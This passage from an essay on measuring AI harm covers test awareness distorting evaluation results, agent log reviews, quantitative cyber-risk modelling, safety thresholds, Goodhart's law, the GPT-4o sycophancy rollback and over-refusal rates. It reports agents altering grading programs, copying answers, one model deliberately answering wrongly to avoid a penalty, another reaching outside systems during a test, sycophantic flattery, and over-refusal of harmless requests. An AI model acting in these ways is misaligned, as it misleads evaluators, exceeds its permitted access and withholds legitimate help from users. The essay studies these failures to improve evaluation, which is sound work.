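Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests. If it lies in 2% of conversations that it takes for real and 0.1% of those it takes for tests, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

That is about a seventh of the rate in real use. Now suppose another model attacks in 20% of runs when it thinks the targets are simulated and 1% when it thinks they are real. Its measured rate is

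0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%

This figure is 18 times too high. Evaluators can't correct either figure without knowing what the model believed in each run, and its written reasoning doesn't reliably show that. Discarding every run in which the model mentions a simulation would not solve the problem, because a model that excuses bad behavior by claiming to be in a simulation would have its worst runs removed and look safer.

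The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Only better training would give users reason to expect the same improvement in real use.

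### Errors that agent logs reveal

An agent may take thousands of steps before a grader marks its work pass or fail. The log records those steps, including the agent's commands, tool responses and often its reasoning. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, compared them with reports from evaluation organisations and found that errors had made some scores too high and others too low.

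Some agents scored too high because they found ways around the task. In hacking tests, agents looked up the answers in online blogs. Other agents copied a solution from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair, or altered the grading program so that it reported success.

Other agents scored too low. In some tests, faulty use of tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and a scoring bug in one test lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer-service test for airline agents and counted how often an agent completed the same task five times out of five. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered the best agents' scores on this measure by nearly 50%.

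In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because it understates the hazard. Graders often count a refusal as a failure, so a model that could carry out an attack but declines to may get the same score as one that doesn't know how. Models can also fail on purpose. OpenAI's o3 once reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty.

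An agent can also pass a test and still take harmful actions. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. Failures vary in severity, but an agent that makes a typing error gets the same failing result as one that deletes a branch of a company's code.

Nobody can read millions of logs by hand, so the reading has to be automated, which introduces its own errors. UK AISI built an automated monitor to find cheating and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since it may miss some cases. The institute also learned from the logs that a configuration mistake had made one of its own tests, a hacking challenge, impossible to solve. In its attempts to cheat on that challenge, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

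Kirgis and colleagues recommend different standards for different questions. To learn whether an agent ever deletes a database, evaluators should search broadly and accept some false alarms, because people can easily check the few cases found.

Anthropic learned this in 2026, when it looked for hacking tests in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 logs and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of logs from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million logs and found no others as serious. The scan flagged only 9.2 million of those logs for possible internet access, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.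 To calculate one, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which a model could actually have reached a real system.

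## From a rate to expected harm and a safety threshold

Estimating harm takes more than an accurate rate of harmful answers in real use. If a model helps with exactly one in every 1,000 requests to break into a company's network, the damage still depends on how many criminals ask, how often they try, whom they attack and how many would have succeeded without the model. A capability score is an even weaker guide to harm because it measures only the hazard.

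In December 2025 SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, published a method for estimating the missing quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to build a risk model, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm and assigns a number to each. The method is meant to let developers make claims such as "if a model scores above this level on a benchmark, we are 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

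### SaferAI's six steps

The researchers first choose scenarios. Their categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is realistic and covers the main ways AI could help attackers.

Next, they split each scenario into four factors, which they multiply together:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

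The chance of success usually needs to be split further, into a chance for each stage the attacker has to complete. If an attack has five stages, and each works 55% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time. If AI raised each stage's success rate to 60%, the whole attack would succeed about 7.8% of the time.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues use crime statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI, and ask an expert to review the estimates. They once tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

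The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that people use to infer the level of a risk. The best models must score well below the maximum on an indicator, or it can't distinguish between them. Researchers must also accept it as a sound test, and its tasks must resemble something in the scenario. Uplift trials could serve as indicators too, but they are expensive and each covers only particular models.

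Experts then estimate how each factor changes with the indicator. For each of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, they answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal gang with full access to the model to succeed in writing this malicious software?" They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. After discussing one another's answers, they can revise their own. Anyone can then look up a new model's benchmark score and read off an estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

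The last step is a simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values to estimate the annual damage. Repeating this many times shows how widely the damage could vary.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Without AI, 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000:

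100 × 10 × 5% × $100,000 = $5 million a year

With AI, all four factors rise:

120 × 15 × 8% × $120,000 = $17.3 million a year

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 14.7% |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37.9% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 | 14.7% |
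| Expected damage | $5 million | $17.3 million | 3.46 | 100% |

An uplift trial might detect the 1.6-fold increase in the chance of success. The damage grows about 3.5-fold because there are also more attackers, who attack more often and take more each time.

Calculating each factor's share takes some care. If the factors changed one at a time, the extra attackers would add $1 million, the extra attempts $2.5 million, the higher success rate $3 million and the larger losses $1 million. That makes $7.5 million, but the actual rise is $12.3 million. The remainder comes from the factors working together, since an extra attempt does more damage when attempts are more likely to succeed. Logarithms solve the problem by turning multiplication into addition:

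share = ln(increase in the factor) ÷ ln(increase in the total)

For attempts, that is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.456, or 32.7%.

The uncertainty in each figure also carries through the multiplication. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that each of the four figures with AI is correct to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the damage estimate should be correct to within a factor of about four, which gives a range of $4.3 million to $69 million. The bottom of that range is below the $5 million baseline, so the experts couldn't quite rule out that AI had made no difference. The average of the simulated results would be about $25 million instead of $17.3 million, because doubling a loss adds more than halving it takes away.

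If all four errors went in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, giving a range from $1.1 million to $276 million. Such errors are plausible because more criminals will probably try an attack if they hear that it works, a connection Murray and colleagues don't yet model. They also point out that if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its scores will be too low.

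### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried out the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by modelling nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. They considered 24 benchmarks as indicators and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model scored the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, in which models must find, exploit or repair real security flaws.

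In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated annual damage was higher when attackers used the best AI models of 2025 than when they used none. The largest relative increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, so that estimate depends heavily on what the estimators assumed a model that is good at hacking puzzles could also do. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

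The estimated damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which software locks a company's files until the company pays. The estimators reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes that raise an average. The lower estimates are therefore poor evidence that AI made anyone safer.

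Most of the estimates came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in the Delphi study. These nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

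The model also estimated the small-business scenario, so the researchers could compare its estimates with those of the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

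The humans may have been wrong. One of them seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of it. But the model made a stranger mistake by sometimes predicting less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions specified that the system could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues think the model's totals may be systematically too low.

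They present the exact numbers as a starting point for criticism and advise against using them for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack defenders should work on first. The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their methods in response, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

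The indicators have quickly become less useful. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks. By October 2025, when the researchers ran their last simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. OpenAI now says its model Astra has found unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so Cybench very probably no longer distinguishes between the leading models. BountyBench left more room to measure improvement, with a best score of 12.5% in the study, but it tests much the same skill that OpenAI describes.

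If the leading models solve every task, the risk model gives them all the same estimate, even if some are much more capable than others. Its estimates for an AI system that can solve every task in both benchmarks are considerably higher than its estimates for 2025. These higher estimates are probably more relevant today, but they describe the least capable system that could get full marks.

### Risk estimates or capability thresholds?

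Leading developers don't normally base their decisions on estimates like these. According to Murray and colleagues, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold would instead limit the harm, for example by requiring a less than 1% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year.

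The main objection to numerical estimates is false precision. A figure of $17.3 million looks like a measurement, even when it is the product of four guesses. The data behind the guesses are thin, since criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Adding up the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk of cybercrime, because they cover only part of it and leave out attacks nobody has tried yet. A developer under pressure to release a model could also adjust each guess slightly until the estimate fell below the limit.

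Capability thresholds also rely on guesses, but developers often don't state them. In the worked example, suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards only if it raises attackers' chance of success above 10%. A model that raises it to 8% passes. That may be reasonable when there are 120 attackers, but with 12,000 attackers the same model would contribute to $1.7 billion of damage a year. A developer that uses only a capability threshold never has to write down how many attackers it expects. It also can't say how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

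Another advantage of numerical estimates is that people can find out when they are wrong, which nobody could do with a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses hardly change, its designers know they have to revise it. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that gangs will make many more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see such an increase. Proving that AI caused it would be harder, because AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

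Some researchers use broad bands instead of exact figures, with each band a large multiple of the one below. This avoids some false precision but still requires people to say roughly what they expect.

For now, I think the estimates are more useful for choosing a capability threshold than for replacing one. Developers can test a model's abilities within days, whereas one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. But if a developer publishes the number of attackers and the damage it assumed when choosing the threshold, others can object to those figures, and the developer can lower the threshold if the figures turn out to be wrong.

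### Who decides what is safe enough

Evaluators often judge a result against a threshold, a value at which a decision changes, for example from releasing a model to delaying it. Evidence can show which side of the threshold a model is on, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

Aviation has one of the best-known safety thresholds. As Murray and colleagues explain, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single plane would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

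No manufacturer could demonstrate this with test flights alone, because by the rule of three it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts. If a plane has three independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A risk model for AI uses the same kind of arithmetic, but its inputs are harder to measure than the failure rate of a pump, and an AI system, unlike a pump, might change its behaviour to get around a safety system.

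The aviation rule specifies both how bad a failure is and how often it may happen. OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for severe harm, in deaths and dollars, but no maximum probability for such harm.

A limit on expected damage wouldn't be enough either. Fifty break-ins a year that cost $100,000 each amount to $5 million in expected annual damage, and so does a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $5 billion. Most people would want stricter rules for the second case. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a given amount. They also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates extreme losses.

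A regulator sets the aviation limit for every manufacturer, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, covers four kinds of large-scale risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Signatories must assess these risks, but they can propose and justify their own criteria for what is acceptable.

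Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps create new biological or chemical weapons. Developers learn more about what a dangerous ability looks like as models improve, so a changed threshold isn't necessarily a looser one.

What a developer promises to do when it reaches a threshold can matter as much as where the threshold is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that Anthropic had dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Airlines don't have that flexibility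 with the rules for their planes, though their regulators have decades of accident data to base the rules on.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to judge the risk from its own models, but it describes that risk in words instead of numbers. For example, it says that the models are "unlikely" to be hiding strong abilities, and that the expected harm from known misalignment (the ways the models are known to pursue goals their developers didn't intend) is "low".

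Words like these are hard to combine. If "unlikely" means 5% to one reader and 30% to another, the first will put the chance of two independent unlikely events both happening at 0.25%, and the second will put it at 9%. Changes in a rating are just as hard to interpret. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low", which might mean the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

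METR examined the misalignment claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

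So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was too weak. The Berkeley fever check had a similar weakness, since infected students passed it too. A safety assessment can't justify much confidence if it would have given much the same result for a more dangerous model.

The reason for the low rating also affects how long it will last. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating will stop being valid as they improve. Reliable safeguards might keep working for longer, but Jurkovic and colleagues had doubts about those as well. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than readers would think.

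The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. The models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey can show how useful a model is to people who work with it every day, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own employer's models.

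A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed in November that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. A developer therefore can't treat a low estimate of present risk as proof that its models are below the threshold. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, the warning may come too late to be useful.

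METR had much better access for the November review, including a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

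## What happens when a metric becomes a target

If a developer can release a model only when its harm score is below a limit, staff have a reason to lower the score, and they can sometimes do that without making the model safer. Economists and psychologists described this kind of problem decades ago.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law now named after him in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that the more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version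 is stronger, since Goodhart wrote only that regularities tend to collapse.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) wrote that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort what it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. If a police department solves 20 of 100 burglaries but leaves 50 of the unsolved ones out of its records, its clearance rate rises from 20% to 40%. Pressure to raise the rate also corrupted the justice system. Campbell describes burglars who got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed.

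Goodhart's regularities break because people act on them. This differs from ordinary measurement error, such as a judge wrongly flagging 5% of harmless answers, which would occur even if nobody cared about the score. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that these regularities are real rather than spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions that existed when the data was collected.

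The pressure that Campbell described can lead to cheating, but a metric can also fail without it. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave schoolchildren extra teaching and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this on operationalist grounds, arguing that the agreed goal was simply a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell reports that they disagreed about coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests. Training a model on requests that resemble those in a benchmark is open to the same disagreement.

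### Four ways a metric fails under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The simplest is selection on noise, which they call regressional. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score, where

score = true safety + noise

The version with the highest score is probably safer than average, but it has probably also been lucky. If safety and noise are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variances, then for a score measured from the average,

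expected safety = score × variance of safety ÷ (variance of safety + variance of noise)

A version that scores 2 units above average is therefore expected to be only 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1 unit safer than average. If both variances are 1, there is also about an 8% chance that it is less safe than average. The gap grows as the developer tries more versions:

| Versions tried | Average score of the winner | Average true safety of the winner |
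|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Nobody has to misbehave for this to happen, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid it.

In the extremal mechanism, a developer extrapolates from a proxy beyond the range in which it worked. Suppose a developer has models that refuse between 60% and 90% of borderline questions about medicines, and finds that users come to less harm with the stricter ones. It could be wrong to infer that refusing 100% would be safer still, because the questions that even the strictest model answered may have come from people who needed to know what to do after an overdose.

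In the causal mechanism, someone changes a proxy that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. Suppose models that often tell users to see a doctor also give safer medical advice, because careful training produces both habits. If a developer adds "see a doctor" to every reply, the proxy improves, but the rest of the advice stays the same.

In the adversarial mechanism, those being measured respond strategically to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, perhaps a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. Similarly, a company that knows which benchmark its customers read can train its model on that benchmark's questions without reducing similar dangers that the benchmark doesn't test.

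AI systems can also exploit a metric during training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model that learns from another model's grades may learn to write longer answers because the grader scores them higher. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between an AI agent that works only on what evaluators check and one that makes its work harder to check. Evaluators can respond to the first by checking more. The paper conjectures, with supporting analysis but no proof, that a capable agent of the second kind might weaken the evaluation faster than people can improve it.

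The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the same four mechanisms to compare evaluation and safety failures in language models, but doesn't claim that all the failures have one cause. That caution is sensible because developers need different remedies for bad luck and for deliberate gaming.

### OpenAI's sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

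OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a rating for each and becomes more likely to write replies like those rated highly. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

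Giving user feedback more weight could make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. As an invented example, suppose the honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while the flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it has 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. The ranking switches at one-third, so several small increases in the weight could each look harmless but together reverse it.

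OpenAI's test results before release were generally good. In A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

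The A/B tests couldn't provide much independent evidence because they relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. If a model has learned to please users, testing whether users are pleased will tend to confirm that the training worked. This resembles the causal mechanism, since flattery can raise approval without improving the advice.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if the metrics looked good.

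Neither that account nor OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the restored one. OpenAI calls the restored version more balanced, but outsiders can't tell from this how large the change was. The explanation of the cause is tentative, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its findings as an early assessment. The testers were right this time, but the episode doesn't show how often testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine.

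In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not when people remain satisfied with a chatbot that keeps agreeing with their delusions.

### Rewarding refusal

Developers have also trained models to refuse requests that look dangerous, but a model can learn to recognise suspicious wording instead of dangerous content. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model refused the more suspiciously worded one and fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem.

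This kind of training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which researchers call over-refusal. If evaluators count only dangerous answers, over-refusal does not worsen the model's score.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward so that it depended on the whole answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions for an attack might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful, safe alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Multiplying matters because averaging the two scores would give the attack instructions 0.5, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55.

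Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models whose training differed only in the safety method. The model with the new reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Across all malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

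Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which scores a bare refusal 1 and safety education 2, so the answers that the new training encourages score higher. A better check used 2,000 prompts and outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the change helped, although OpenAI ran the study on its own models.

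Other researchers have revised how they score refusals. *Pragma-VL* (2026) scores a bare refusal 0 on a scale from −2 to 2 and reserves higher scores for refusals that explain the risk. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the lowest helpfulness grade to a model that refuses a harmless request. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) counts a safe partial answer as a third option besides answering and refusing, but still treats refusal as valid in some cases.

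In September 2026 Anthropic published side-by-side results for harmful and harmless requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. "Bare" means the model without a system prompt, and "app" means with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's chatbot.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: bare | App | Harmless requests refused: bare | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
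| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | – | 0.03% | – |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests and gave the most harmful responses. Many of those responses were partial answers. In one, the model wouldn't give a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use, though some public health workers would probably count them as successes.

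With the app's instructions, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, but the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how many requests are harmful. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, then for every 10,000 requests the instructions would prevent about five harmful responses and add 34 refusals of harmless requests, or roughly seven refusals for each harmful response prevented.

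These figures leave out the separate safety filters that Anthropic adds to its products, which can matter much more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested Fable 5 in June 2026, the product refused about 35% of a set of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, often switching to a weaker model midway. The testing company Vals AI reported that the product refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contained far more technical science than ordinary conversations do, so the rates don't apply to most users. But a reader who saw only the bare model's refusal rate of 0.01% would have had little idea how often the product refused biologists' questions.

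Anthropic changed the filters in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 in September and found that its safeguards still refused many biological tasks, including benign ones.

### Which remedies work against which mechanism

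Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, so it works against strategic behaviour. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, repeated testing leaks information even when the questions stay secret. A developer that tries 100 versions on a hidden test and keeps the best has still selected on noise. To get a fair estimate, evaluators should test the winner once more on new questions. Secrecy doesn't solve the extremal problem, because a model that refuses everything passes a hidden refusal test as easily as a public one.

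Replacing tests regularly also makes gaming harder, and it helps when models have reached the top of the old test. In its September results, Anthropic dropped a hacking benchmark for that reason and replaced a test on influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens. In the new test, partial help counts as harmful. Scores from the old and new tests aren't comparable, so evaluators need to run older models on the new test. They also have to keep finding realistic questions, or the test will gradually stop measuring the harm.

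Averaging several metrics reduces noise if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, averaging two such tests would halve the variance of the noise, and the expected safety of a version that scored 2 units above average would rise from 1 to 1.33 units above average. Using metrics that tend to trade off against each other, such as the rates of harmful answers and over-refusals, also helps developers detect a model that does very well on one at the expense of the other. Developers should report these metrics separately instead of averaging them.

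Using several metrics doesn't help if they share a flaw. OpenAI's training and A/B tests, for example, both relied on users' approval. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes how an AI agent told to make code less complex might split it into too many small functions, which improves the complexity score but makes the code harder to read. The paper recommends using several independent metrics and regularly checking whether a better score matches people's judgement of the code.

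Outcome checks are the best remedy for the causal and extremal mechanisms. They compare the metric with the harm itself, or with something closer to the harm than the metric is. In medicine, the CAST trial showed that reducing extra heartbeats didn't reduce deaths. An AI developer that adds a warning to every reply could check whether fewer people then follow dangerous advice. Such checks are slow, and for rare catastrophes nobody can wait for the outcome. They can also become targets. If a company rewards staff for fewer reports of harm, staff might make the reporting form harder to find.

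Separating the people who measure a model from the people who develop it mainly guards against strategic behaviour. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers. AI developers don't always separate the roles. In ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own attack had exploited the intended flaw. An automatic check first confirmed that the attack had worked, which limited how much a biased judge could distort the results, but a different judge would have been better.

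An outside evaluator still has to deal with noise and bad proxies. It may also depend on the developer for money or access, as METR did when Anthropic withheld evidence from its published review. And a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, whoever runs the test.

*Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, recommends combining most of these measures with human oversight. Using them together makes sense because keeping a test secret doesn't fix a bad proxy, and even a well-chosen proxy can fail once developers know the questions. Human testers can sometimes notice a problem that no metric covers, as OpenAI's did, but they need enough authority to delay a release.

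### When pressure improves the real thing

A noisy metric can still be a useful target, although people sometimes cite Goodhart's law as if every target were useless. The winning version was only half as safe as its score suggested, but it was still expected to be 1 unit safer than a version the developer would have got by ignoring the scores and choosing at random. Choosing from 100 versions instead of ten increased both the exaggeration in the winner's score and its expected safety.

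A target can also lead people to improve what the metric measures. OpenAI's new reward was a target, and reviewers who hadn't seen its safety policy judged the resulting answers both slightly safer and more useful. When Anthropic set out to reduce false alarms about biology, far fewer users lost access to the stronger model. Neither measure was perfect, but in both cases a real improvement was the most direct way to get a better score.

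Using a metric as a target may do some good even if the metric stops working as a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. The students' scores on two tests may then agree less closely than before, but the students aren't necessarily worse off. Similarly, if every developer trained its models until they refused all requests for bomb-making instructions, however people worded them, a refusal test could no longer show which model was safest, but it would be harder to get help building a bomb.

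## One harm measured in several ways: chatbots and users in mental distress

People who are suicidal, delusional or very lonely sometimes turn to chatbots, and the conversation could deepen a suicidal crisis, strengthen a delusion, or make someone so dependent on the chatbot that they withdraw from other people. To measure this harm, researchers need to know how people were before they used the chatbot, how they were afterwards, and how they would have been without it. Researchers can't observe the last of these, so they have to estimate it from other people or from the same people at other times.

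### How OpenAI defined and counted distress
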